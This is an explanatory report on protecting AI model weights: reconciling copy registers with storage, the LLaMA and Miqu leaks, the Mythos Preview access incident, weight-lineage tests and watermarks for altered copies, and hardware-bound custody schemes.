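Google's approach uses Sigstore, a set of signing tools that records signatures in a public log, where anyone can look for suspicious ones. This works well for published models, but a company may not want a public record that its unreleased model exists. The OpenSSF format allows for that by accepting private logs and a company's own keys. The OpenSSF group also wants to add the training data sources and the hardware to the signed file, which would protect part of the lineage record from later changes.

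### Reconciliation, step by step

A laboratory that wants to know how many copies of version 7 it has needs to keep a copy register alongside the model registry and compare that register with its disks. No standard procedure exists for doing this with weights, so the steps below adapt ordinary stocktaking.

1. **Export the register.** The security team saves a dated list of every entry, with its hash and location. It adds the hashes of all other registered versions and checkpoints, since those are also worth finding.
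2. **List the places to search.** These include storage arrays, cloud accounts, the disks inside servers and the backup system. The list comes from the equipment inventory, so a machine missing from the inventory will be missing from the search.
3. **Collect candidates.** A program goes through each place and notes every file that could be part of a registered model.
4. **Compute the hashes.** The program reads each candidate in full and calculates its fingerprint on the spot, so the weights don't have to move.
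5. **Match the two lists.** A file matches an entry only if both the hash and the location agree.
6. **Investigate what is left over.** The team works through copies without entries and entries without copies.

Before deleting a copy that is not in the register, the team should find out who made it and when, because a deleted file is hard to investigate. If someone still needs the copy, the team can approve it and add it to the register with an expiry date.

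A register entry with no matching copy may be harmless, since an engineer may have replaced a failed disk or moved the files and forgotten to update the register. But a backup drive missing from its locked cupboard is more worrying than an unregistered file on a guarded server, because someone else may now have the drive.

Sometimes a file is in the right place but has the wrong hash. The disk may have corrupted it, or someone may have replaced the model with another version.

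The team has to compare entries one by one, because the totals can match even when the register is wrong. Suppose a registered backup has disappeared and a researcher has made an unregistered copy. The register lists twelve copies and the search finds twelve, although the laboratory has lost one copy and doesn't know who made another.

### Fifteen copies, thirteen known

The hypothetical laboratory runs its first reconciliation. Its staff connect the three backups for the search and find all twelve registered copies. They also find an unregistered thirteenth, with the same hash, on an old storage array at the training site. An engineer had put it there to test the array and forgotten about it.

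Two more copies exist. One is a 0.5-terabyte copy that a researcher quantised to 4 bits per weight. It is on a server that the team searched, but its hash matches nothing on the list, so recognising such copies takes other methods. The other is an exact copy on a server that the laboratory moved to a partner's office last year. Nobody searched that server because the equipment inventory no longer includes it.

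| Copies of the finished model | Number | In the register | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered copies | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Forgotten copy on the old array | 1 | No | Yes |
| 4-bit copy on a searched server | 1 | No | No, because its hash differs |
| Copy on the server at the partner's office | 1 | No | No, because nobody searched there |
| **Total** | **15** | **12** | **13** |

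Fifteen copies exist, but the register lists only twelve, and the security team has found only one of the three missing from it. The team deletes that copy or adds it to the register, then reports that it has resolved the discrepancy, although two copies remain unknown to the laboratory.

The next search will show a perfect match between the register and the disks, even though both lists still omit two copies. The result will look better but be less informative. A clean result means that the search found nothing new in the places it covered, using the hashes it had. A board that receives such a result should therefore ask which places were searched and which kinds of file the search could recognise.

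The laboratory can measure part of what its search misses. Someone outside the security team could add the hashes of ten harmless test files to the search list, put the files on ordinary servers, and see how many the search finds. If it finds only six, the search is poor. Finding all ten is limited evidence that the search is thorough, because a search that misses a quarter of such files would still find all ten about one time in eighteen. The test also can't measure the chance of overlooking a machine that the tester doesn't know about either.

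### Access logs as a second source

A search finds only the files that exist that day in the places the team looks. Storage access logs, which record who opened which file and when, can also catch the copying itself, because anyone who copies version 7 has to read all 2 terabytes of it and the storage system can log that.

The logs could lead the laboratory to both copies that its search missed, without anyone having to recognise the copies themselves. They might show a researcher's server reading the whole model and then writing a file a quarter of its size. They might also show a full read early last year by a server that has since disappeared from the equipment inventory.

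If the laboratory keeps its logs for only 90 days, they won't show copies made last year. They would also miss a copy made from an offline backup, unless the machine that read the drive kept its own record.

The laboratory has 500 loaded copies in its processors' memory, and each may read all the weights from storage when it restarts. If each restarts once a week, the logs contain 500 complete reads a week that create no lasting copy, so an alert for every complete read would be useless. A better rule uses the list of machines allowed to hold loaded copies and raises an alert when any other machine reads a large part of the weights. The EU Code's alerts for copying to unmanaged devices work on a similar principle, but this rule would also flag a company server that has no reason to read version 7.

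The rule wouldn't catch an approved serving machine that kept a copy of the weights on its own disk. A search that included the disks inside serving machines would, so the laboratory needs both.

### The cost of looking

Hashing is slow because the program has to read every byte. At 1 gigabyte per second, one 2-terabyte copy takes about 33 minutes. Hashing thirteen copies in a row takes a little over seven hours, and a slow backup disk could take several times as long as a fast one. A laboratory can run this check once a month.

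Hashing everything else would take much longer. If the laboratory has 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of training data, experiment results and other files, reading all of it at the same speed would take almost four months. The laboratory could use many machines at once, but they would compete with training and serving for storage access.

An exact copy of a file has the same length as the original. A storage system can list file lengths without reading the contents, so the program can find every exact copy by hashing only the files whose length matches. The hash is still needed because all the checkpoints of one model have the same length, which is how the Pythia mix-up escaped notice.

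The length test would also miss the 4-bit copy. To have a chance of finding it, the laboratory would have to list every large file or folder, whatever its hash, and ask each owner what it is. This would produce many more false alarms, because training data and saved experiments are also large.

Exact matches also produce false alarms. The search may find a temporary download on a serving machine, a backup snapshot that includes the weights, or one of the decoys that RAND recommends. Suppose a weekly search raises 40 alerts, one of which is a real problem, and each takes half an hour to check. The team would spend more than 1,000 hours a year checking them, and after a few months somebody would probably start closing alerts without looking. The laboratory can reduce the number of alerts by approving particular folders for temporary copies, with a time limit, but any extra copy in such a folder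 would then go unnoticed until the limit ran out.

The search program is also a risk, because it must be able to read every copy the laboratory owns. If the copies are encrypted, it needs the keys too, because the same weights encrypted with two different keys have different bytes and can be matched only after decryption. The laboratory could limit the risk by treating the program as vetted software under RAND's SL3. A hashing program suits that rule well, since it reads 2 terabytes but needs to return only 64 characters for each file.

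### A map for thieves

A thief who obtained a complete copy register would know where every copy is and who looks after it, and could pick the copy with the weakest protection or the custodian who seems easiest to bribe or threaten. The laboratory therefore has to protect the register about as carefully as the weights.

Ordinary registry software has had serious security flaws. RAND listed four critical flaws in MLflow that became public in January 2024 alone. In February 2026, Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that reports software flaws to their makers, disclosed that MLflow's login system had a built-in default password. MLflow has since corrected this.

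In August 2026 attackers were exploiting another critical flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) reported that it affected every version of MLflow before 3.15.0 and that the US government had added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026) reported that attackers were using it to steal passwords and other secrets. This is serious for anyone who keeps weights in the cloud, because the registry contains the address of the files and a stolen cloud password may give access to them.

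MLflow has improved its protections, but a company has to set some of them up. Staff must turn on the login requirement, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* describes defences included since version 3.5.0, and says their default settings suit a developer's own computer but a production system needs explicit settings. A research team that installed MLflow for a quick experiment and kept using it could easily have skipped both steps. Frontier developers may well run registries of their own design. Attackers would know less about the flaws in those, but fewer outsiders would have looked for them.

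The laboratory can limit how much one break-in reveals by splitting its records. AWS describes two ways to arrange registries, one with a central account that stores all the models and one in which each business unit keeps and registers its own. With separate registries, a thief who broke into one would learn the locations of only that unit's copies. But the security team would have to gather every unit's list before each reconciliation, and if a unit forgot to send its list, its copies would be left out. The laboratory could instead keep one central register and store the locations in a separate list under the same identifiers. The register would show that W-0003 is a copy of the finished model, and the location list would show that W-0003 is in room 114. The team would combine the two only for a search.

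A thief who can edit the register is more dangerous than one who can only read it, because a false entry would make a stolen or unauthorised copy look approved. The people who can make copies should therefore not be able to write approvals. A log like the one in Xun's study of Pythia would also help. The software could only add entries to it, and the entries formed a chain of fingerprints, so changing an old entry would break the links after it. Xun used MD5, an old fingerprint method that is good enough for catching accidents. RAND notes that attackers have exploited weaknesses in MD5 to forge a Microsoft certificate, so a copy register should use a stronger method such as SHA-256. The log would also preserve old entries, including those for drives the laboratory has wiped or lost.

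## The Llama and Mistral leaks: copies passed on by authorised recipients

Reconciliation works only on machines the developer can search. When a developer gives its weights to someone outside the company, it has to trust that person to keep them private. The two best-known leaks of language-model weights, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, seem to have started with approved recipients.

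### LLaMA: online within a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It said it would release the models for non-commercial research and decide each access request individually. Academics and people working in government, civil society and industry research laboratories could apply. Successful applicants downloaded the weights and kept them on their own machines. Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests, according to The New York Times (2023).

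On Friday 3 March, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the files. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it on to others. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several more torrents followed. At 2 bytes per weight, even the largest of the four models takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a large USB stick.

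The leaked copy was easy to recognise because whoever posted it said what it was. A programmer who downloaded the models from Meta found that they exactly matched the files in the torrent, so a search by content hash would also have identified the leaked copy.

The leaked package contained a unique identifier that Meta used to trace leaks, according to Analytics India Magazine. Programmers who looked at it took it to be the personal download link that Meta had sent to one approved applicant. If so, Meta could probably have found the applicant's name in its records. That would not have proved that the applicant posted the files, since someone else could have used the link.

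Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the decision to share the model with researchers. Analytics India Magazine reported seeing no action from Meta in the first few days, and the torrent stayed up. Meta then appears to have begun filing copyright takedown requests, and a copy on GitHub went offline.

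The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual users. But removal does not affect files that people have already saved, and a determined user can find a copy posted elsewhere.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to track the model's distribution. With a copy register, Meta could have answered the first question within minutes. The register would have helped little with the last, because the people who downloaded the torrent had no reason to report to Meta. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API, which would have avoided giving them copies.

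### Miqu: a model without a label

The second leak was harder to recognise because nobody said who had made the model, called "miqu-1-70b", when it appeared on 4chan in late January 2024. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French company Mistral had published, and that in one test only GPT-4 did better. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked a new model on purpose, since the company often released models with little notice, while others suspected an employee or a customer (VentureBeat).

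Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. In a post on 31 January, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduces, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The leaked file was a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch did not explain how Mistral identified the customer. The watermark may have revealed who it was, if each customer's copy carried a different one. A shared watermark would have shown only that the model was Mistral's, and the company would have needed other evidence, such as a confession or a list of who had received that version. Either way, searching for the original model's hash would not have found the quantised copy.

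Mistral responded quickly, within a few days of the model appearing on 4chan. But Mensch called it an old model, so the employee could have had the files for months by then. If the employee had kept them private, Mistral might never have found out.

Mistral could still end the customer's early access or make any claim the contract allowed, but it could not get the model back. Its main consolation was that the model was out of date, and Mensch hinted that Mistral had since made better ones.

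### Two hundred correct entries

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory lends its finished model to 200 outside researchers and adds their copies to the register, which already lists its own twelve. One researcher then posts the files online. When the laboratory checks, it finds its twelve copies on its own disks, and all 200 researchers truthfully confirm that their copies are where they should be. The register's 212 entries are all correct, but they don't include the copy posted online, which anyone can download.

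The register is more useful once an investigation begins. If the leak happened on 3 March, researchers who received their files after that date are not suspects, which might cut the list from 200 to 80. The list might fall to 30 if some of the remaining researchers had received only a smaller version of the model.

Marking the copies could narrow 30 possible sources of a leak to one. If the laboratory hides a different mark in the weights of each copy, each copy also has a different content hash, so the laboratory can trace an unaltered leaked file from its hash alone. A quantised copy like Miqu has a new hash, so tracing it depends on the hidden mark surviving quantisation.

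Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked. The researcher whose mark turns up might have posted the model, but so might a colleague with access to the same server or a thief who broke into it. The laboratory can look up the copy's custodian and date in its inventory and start investigating from there, and the custodian's access logs might show who was responsible.

Mistral's leak also shows why counting copies can understate the risk when the recipients are companies. Suppose each person who can open the files has a 1-in-1,000 chance of posting them. If a laboratory gives copies to 200 researchers, the chance that at least one posts them is about 18%. If it instead gives copies to five customers, and 40 employees at each can open them, its register lists only five outside copies, but the risk is the same because 200 people still have access. Limiting access to one person at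 each customer would reduce the chance to about 0.5%. A register entry for a customer's copy should therefore include the number of people who can read it, as well as the name of whoever signed for it.

This calculation is rough, like Nevo's about dishonest employees. Customers' employees are probably easier to deter than strangers who applied through a form, because they have jobs to lose. Yet both models leaked, although Meta gave weights to individuals it barely knew and Mistral gave them to a few selected customers. The surest way to prevent such a leak is to let outsiders use the model without giving them the weights, an option the senators raised with Meta.

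### Mythos Preview: outsiders without a copy

Anthropic took that approach with Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that the company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Selected organisations could use it for defensive work under Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, describes the scheme as restricting access to secure partner and vendor environments.

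A small group of outsiders gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later (summarised in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group belonged to a private online forum, and one member worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The others reportedly got in with that member's credentials. Bloomberg's source, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration, said the group had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) described the group as a handful of people in a Discord chat.

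Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had seen no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. It later investigated contractor misuse, which probably included this access, and found that nobody had taken any weights.

The outsiders reportedly made no copy, so a copy register would have had nothing to record. The useful records here are the list of accounts and the log of each account's activity. A company that checked them might notice one contractor's login in use from several places at once.

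Anthropic was still in a much better position than Meta or Mistral, because it could cut off the outsiders' access to the model by cancelling the credentials and could read its logs to learn what they had asked. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, while the developer of a downloadable model cannot make anyone install the fix.

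Access can still give away some of a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three US agencies said six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation produces a new model with different weights, so it creates no stolen copy of the original weights for a register to track.

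### No confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They evidently do not count LLaMA or Miqu, presumably because the companies had voluntarily given those weights to the recipients who passed them on. They mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

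Most of the security incidents that drew attention in 2026 were of other kinds. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that companies use internally, lists several at Anthropic. In March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The essay also mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

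In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI employee over a hidden audio recorder at the company. The charge concerns the interception of conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). An insider could collect a good deal of secret information this way without accessing the weights.

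Someone may have stolen weights without the theft appearing in this record. A theft enters the record only if the developer notices it, establishes what happened and tells the public. Noticing is hard because a theft leaves the original file in place, and a developer usually can't watch a recipient's machines for signs of copying.

A company that does notice may also keep quiet, since neither the EU Code nor California's law generally requires it to tell the public.

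Suppose that developers notice half of all thefts, confirm half of those, and disclose 40% of the confirmed ones. The public would then learn of one theft in ten. If there had been three thefts, the chance that the public had heard of none would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Someone who initially gave three thefts and no thefts a 50% chance each should, after hearing of none, still put the chance of three at about 42%.

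The figures are made up, and better monitoring would change the answer a great deal. If nine in ten thefts became public, the chance of hearing about none of three thefts would be one in a thousand, and the absence of reports would be strongly reassuring. But the evidence on monitoring is not encouraging. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at roughly RAND's SL3, which is not designed to stop states, and states are also the thieves with the most reason to keep a stolen model to themselves.

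The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became public because the leakers posted the weights where anyone could find them. Without those posts, Meta and Mistral would have had little reason to suspect the recipients. Known cases therefore come disproportionately from people who wanted to share a model, and they are poor evidence of how many copies are held by people who want to keep them secret.

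## Recognising a copy after it has been altered

Someone who keeps a copied model private has ordinary reasons to change it, such as making it cheaper to run or training it for a particular job. Any change, such as Miqu's quantisation, gives the copy a different content hash, so a search for the original's hash won't find it. Recognising an altered copy requires a weight-lineage test, which measures how much two models' weights have in common.

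### Four changes that break a hash

Quantising, fine-tuning or merging a model changes its weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Saving a model in another format changes the bytes even if the weights stay the same. The usual converter for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also reorders some rows of weights in Llama-type models, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA*.

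A lineage test produces a similarity score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the score above which a model counts as a copy. The right threshold depends on how similar unrelated models are to each other. If it is too high, the test misses real copies, and if it is too low, the test flags unrelated models, which a content hash practically never does.

### Comparing the numbers directly

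The simplest test is cosine similarity. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0.

Quantisation barely changes the score. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, also called modelDNA, gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B a score of 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. This kind of comparison would probably have found the 4-bit copy that the hypothetical laboratory's search missed.

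The comparison is also quick, because modelDNA reads only a sample. It chooses which positions to read based on each matrix's place in the model, so it always samples the same positions in two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, or 2% at most. At the same proportion, it would read at most 40 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte file. At 1 gigabyte per second, that takes under a minute, while hashing the whole file takes 33 minutes.

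Another simple measure is the distance between two models' weights, found by adding up the differences between weights in the same position. A lightly fine-tuned copy stays close to its original, while a separately trained model is far from it.

Both measures fail if the weights are no longer in matching positions. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, rearranged the internals of four public fine-tuned models without changing their answers, and cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal. Adding layers causes a similar problem. For SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, modelDNA reported no match.

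In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compare models of different sizes by how the overall size of the weights in each layer changes from the first layer to the last. In tests on more than 110 pairs, this separated unrelated models from different-sized members of one series better than earlier measures. The method could help identify who made an unlabelled model, but it adds less to a search for copies, since a company's small model is not a copy of its large one.

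### What a single checkpoint carries

Thakur and Khoury's test gets around the ordering problem by comparing products of matrices. A matrix is a grid of weights. In most language models, each layer works out a correction and adds it to a running list of numbers, using one matrix to read from the list and another to write back to it. The test works as follows:

1. For each layer, multiply the two matrices. The result is a square grid, M. Rearranging the layer's internal parts changes both matrices but leaves M the same.
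2. Find the average of the numbers on M's diagonal and subtract it from each of them.
3. Treat what remains as one long list.
4. Compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other by cosine similarity, and pair up the layers so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Average the similarity over the pairs. This is the lineage score.

Subtracting the average removes what all models of this design share. Training gives the diagonal of M a strong common value, usually negative, so even separately trained models have similar diagonals. When Thakur and Khoury used only the strength of the diagonal, they ranked related pairs above unrelated ones just 42% of the time, worse than chance.

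This example uses invented grids with two rows and two columns.

| Model | M, row by row | After the subtraction | Similarity to the original before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3, 1 / 2, −5 | 1, 1 / 2, −1 | | |
| Fine-tuned copy | −2.9, 1.1 / 2, −4.9 | 1, 1.1 / 2, −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated model | −5, −1 / 1, −3 | −1, −1 / 1, 1 | 0.83 | −0.19 |

Before the subtraction, the unrelated model looks related because both diagonals are strongly negative. Real grids have hundreds or thousands of rows, so chance similarities nearly cancel out. In Thakur and Khoury's small language models, the subtraction cut the average similarity between separately trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

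The shared diagonal pattern appeared in six model families: GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA-2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The lineage score was tested on fewer models. The main language-model experiment used models with GPT-2's design and about 30 million parameters. It compared three originals with altered copies and with unrelated models.

| What happened to the model | Models compared | Average score |
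|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a small add-on, then combined with it | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned directly | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of the weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled (a new model trained to imitate the original) | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained separately | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for a real descendant was 0.855 and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.004, so the test made no errors on these 45 pairs. It also worked on public models. Two fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored above 0.99 when compared with it. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven separately trained models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less.

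These results don't establish a false-alarm rate, and Thakur and Khoury don't claim one. They call two models related if the pair scores higher than every known unrelated model. With seven unrelated models, this rule guarantees only that a new unrelated model has at most a one-in-eight chance of being flagged. The wide gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 suggests the real rate is much lower, but seven models are too few to tell how much lower.

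The test needs the weights of both models, which must have the same number of layers and the same width. It doesn't show which model came first. The score still worked after 4-bit quantisation and merging, but Thakur and Khoury tried these only on very small networks. In another small network, a deliberate attempt to hide the relationship lowered the score to the level of an unrelated model while raising the network's error by only 1.5%. Thakur and Khoury don't know whether the same would happen with large models.

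They also used no mixture-of-experts language models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel parts, called experts. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) calls this the dominant design for frontier models. A developer with such a model would have to adapt the score and test it again.

### Working out who descends from whom

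A high score can be correct without indicating that the finished model was copied. The hypothetical laboratory's finished model descends from base model B-4, so any other model fine-tuned from B-4 would probably score high against it. To interpret a high score, the laboratory therefore needs to know how the models descend from one another.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. They link the models whose weights are closest together. To decide which of two linked models came first, they look at how many weights lie far from the average, because this number tends to rise during general training and fall during fine-tuning. They then calculate the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

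The method was tested on more than 500 models, mostly for recognising images. It identified 94% of the links between models correctly, including their direction, when all the models were fully fine-tuned, and 83% when the collection mixed two kinds of fine-tuning. Quantising half the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, someone has to specify whether each model had general training or fine-tuning, and the method assumes that each model has only one parent.

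*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models is the parent of the other. When two models are fine-tuned from one parent for different jobs, their weights move away from the parent's in largely unrelated directions, so the angle between them, measured from the parent, is about 90 degrees. Measured from one of the children, the angle between the parent and the other child is about 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. The model with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent.

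This rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of cases on a collection of 176 language models from 16 families. Li and colleagues checked its picks against what uploaders had written on Hugging Face, which could be wrong in some cases. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation.

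Merged models have more than one parent, so a simple family tree can't represent them. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a merge as a weighted sum of its parents and calculate the proportions that best reproduce it. The makers of one public model, Monarch-7B, published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three other models, and the calculation gave 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. modelDNA still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were nearly identical. The calculation also needs a list of possible parents, and if the real ones are missing, the percentages don't describe the recipe.

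### Marks put into the weights on purpose

A leak can be traced through a hidden mark in each recipient's copy only if the mark survives changes to the weights and the copy register records who received which mark.

Liu and colleagues designed marks that identify individual copies of mixture-of-experts models. The developer prepares 64 small changes to the weights, arranged as 16 positions with four options each. Each copy gets one option in every position, which allows more than 4 billion different codes. Adding a code takes a few seconds on a desktop computer. The developer can read the code from a leaked copy by comparing its weights with the secret, unmarked original, or by giving the model secret phrases and seeing which experts they activate.

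The marks held up well in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which used five models of up to about 30 billion parameters:

- **Quantisation.** Comparing the weights still recovered every code at 3 bits per weight.
- **Fine-tuning.** After 300 small training steps, the secret phrases still recovered at least 98% of the code. This was a light test, far short of the additional training that CodeLlama had.
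- **Removing experts.** After removal of a quarter of the experts from the marked layers, the phrases recovered only 69–77% of the code, but comparing the weights recovered all of it.
- **Merging.** If several recipients average their copies, the result contains a mixture of their codes. With 100 recipients, the standard code identified every member of a group of up to 20. With 10,000 recipients, it did so only for groups of up to five.

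Liu and colleagues did not report merging a marked copy with a different model, which is the more usual kind of merge.

Other evidence on whether marks survive alteration is mixed. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mark that survived fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and recipients combining their copies. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several organisations train together, found that simple marks identified a single leaker but failed when leakers combined their copies. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 review by Lukas and colleagues, which found no mark for image-recognition models that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. Developers of marks usually choose the attacks they test against, so a thief may well use one they didn't test.

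Marks can also make a model slightly worse. Liu and colleagues' marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on a set of school maths problems. A frontier developer might accept that loss in a copy it lends out, but probably not in the one its customers use.

### When an investigator has only the answers

A company can run a lineage test on every file its search program can read, but an investigator who finds a suspicious online service outside the company may only be able to send it questions.

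A mark makes an altered copy much easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 complete codes by asking each copy 128 questions and reading only the text of its answers.

Two models' answers can show that they are related even without a mark. Nikolic and colleagues developed a test that uses only these answers, and Li and colleagues ran it on 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The reported rates imply that it identified 146 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair. The test doesn't show which model in a pair came first.

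It is much harder to determine which of two related models is the parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 small family trees and tried to recover them from the probabilities that each model gave to particular texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and later descendants partly inherit this increase. The method found the right parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% of the time with similar examples that the models hadn't trained on, compared with about one time in six for guessing. The investigator has to know which tasks the models were fine-tuned for, and the service has to reveal its probabilities. With access to the weights, measuring the distances between models found every link in the same trees, but not which model was the parent.

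Investigators also can't reliably tell a copy from a distilled imitation by comparing answers. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models agreed with the originals more often than separately trained models did, yet the distilled models' lineage scores were close to zero. An investigator who finds similar answers therefore still needs the suspect model's weight file to show that somebody copied the weights. Liu and colleagues expect developers to get this file by, for example, obtaining a court order or buying a leaked copy.

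### A hundred innocent models

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if real copies are rare. Suppose a laboratory stores 10,000 models, of which three are unregistered copies of its finished model and the rest are unrelated to it. Suppose also that the test catches all three copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. It would flag about 103 models, of which about 100 would be false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

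Checking the 103 flagged files at half an hour each would take about 50 hours, which is feasible because the laboratory can ask each file's owner what it is. It could also run a different kind of test on the 103, although both tests may be wrong about the same models. In a real laboratory, many of the 10,000 models would be legitimate experiments descended from B-4. The test would flag those too, so the laboratory would need its register to identify the approved ones.

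A lower false-alarm rate would help but is hard to prove. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were fully independent, the true rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 300 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated models. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 comparisons without a false alarm.

Outside the laboratory, a false alarm could become a public accusation of theft. Bin Adil and Aamir consider this the worst error their tool can make, so it reports a match only above an estimated probability of 90% and calls results between 50% and 90% inconclusive. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 29,000 of them. A developer looking there for its stolen model should first rule out anything uploaded before the model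 existed or with a different width or number of layers. This filter would miss a copy with layers added or removed, but if it left 200 candidates, the same test would wrongly flag about two.

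## Weight Custody Manifest: customer-held copies that open only on approved hardware

A lineage test helps only after an investigator has found a suspicious model. A developer that supplies weights to customers would rather make any extra copy useless from the start. In September 2026 OPAQUE published an open specification for this, called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which uses processor features to hide a running program's memory from whoever operates the machine.

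### Why a contract is not enough

Customers increasingly want to run models on machines they control. Mistral AI, a French developer, argues in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that every company and country should control the models it uses and choose where they run. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that customers are also asking AI laboratories to supply frontier models to sovereign clouds, which keep computing within one country's borders. OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos is an early case of a leading model running on a customer's machine.

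A contract can forbid the customer to make further copies, but once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer has no technical way to enforce the ban and usually can't check compliance. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design for running proprietary models on customers' machines in which the model's provider has no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs. A bank or a ministry would insist on that restriction, which prevents the provider from reconciling its inventory with the copies the customer holds.

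Ordinary encryption protects the weights in transit to the customer and on the customer's disks, but the processor can only compute on decrypted weights. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the same gap for customers' data, which is readable in memory while a model processes it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warned in a submission to the UK government that dumping a machine's memory gives an attacker a perfect copy of the weights.

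Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, and RAND's 2024 report already recommended it for weights. Companies have mostly sold it as a way to protect customers' data from the provider. The Canadian developer Cohere, for example, uses it to assure customers that Cohere can't see their data. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer".

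### How a machine gets the key

WCM involves three parties. The builder made the model, the customer runs it, and the custodian operates a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key and decides who gets it. Siddique explains the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, and Pogorelec gives a shorter independent account. It works like this:

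1. The builder encrypts the weights and writes a manifest. This file identifies the weights and states the release conditions, including which versions of the serving software may have the key and what evidence the chips must supply. The builder and the custodian both sign it.
2. The custodian fixes that manifest in the broker in advance, so a customer can't turn up with a more generous one of its own.
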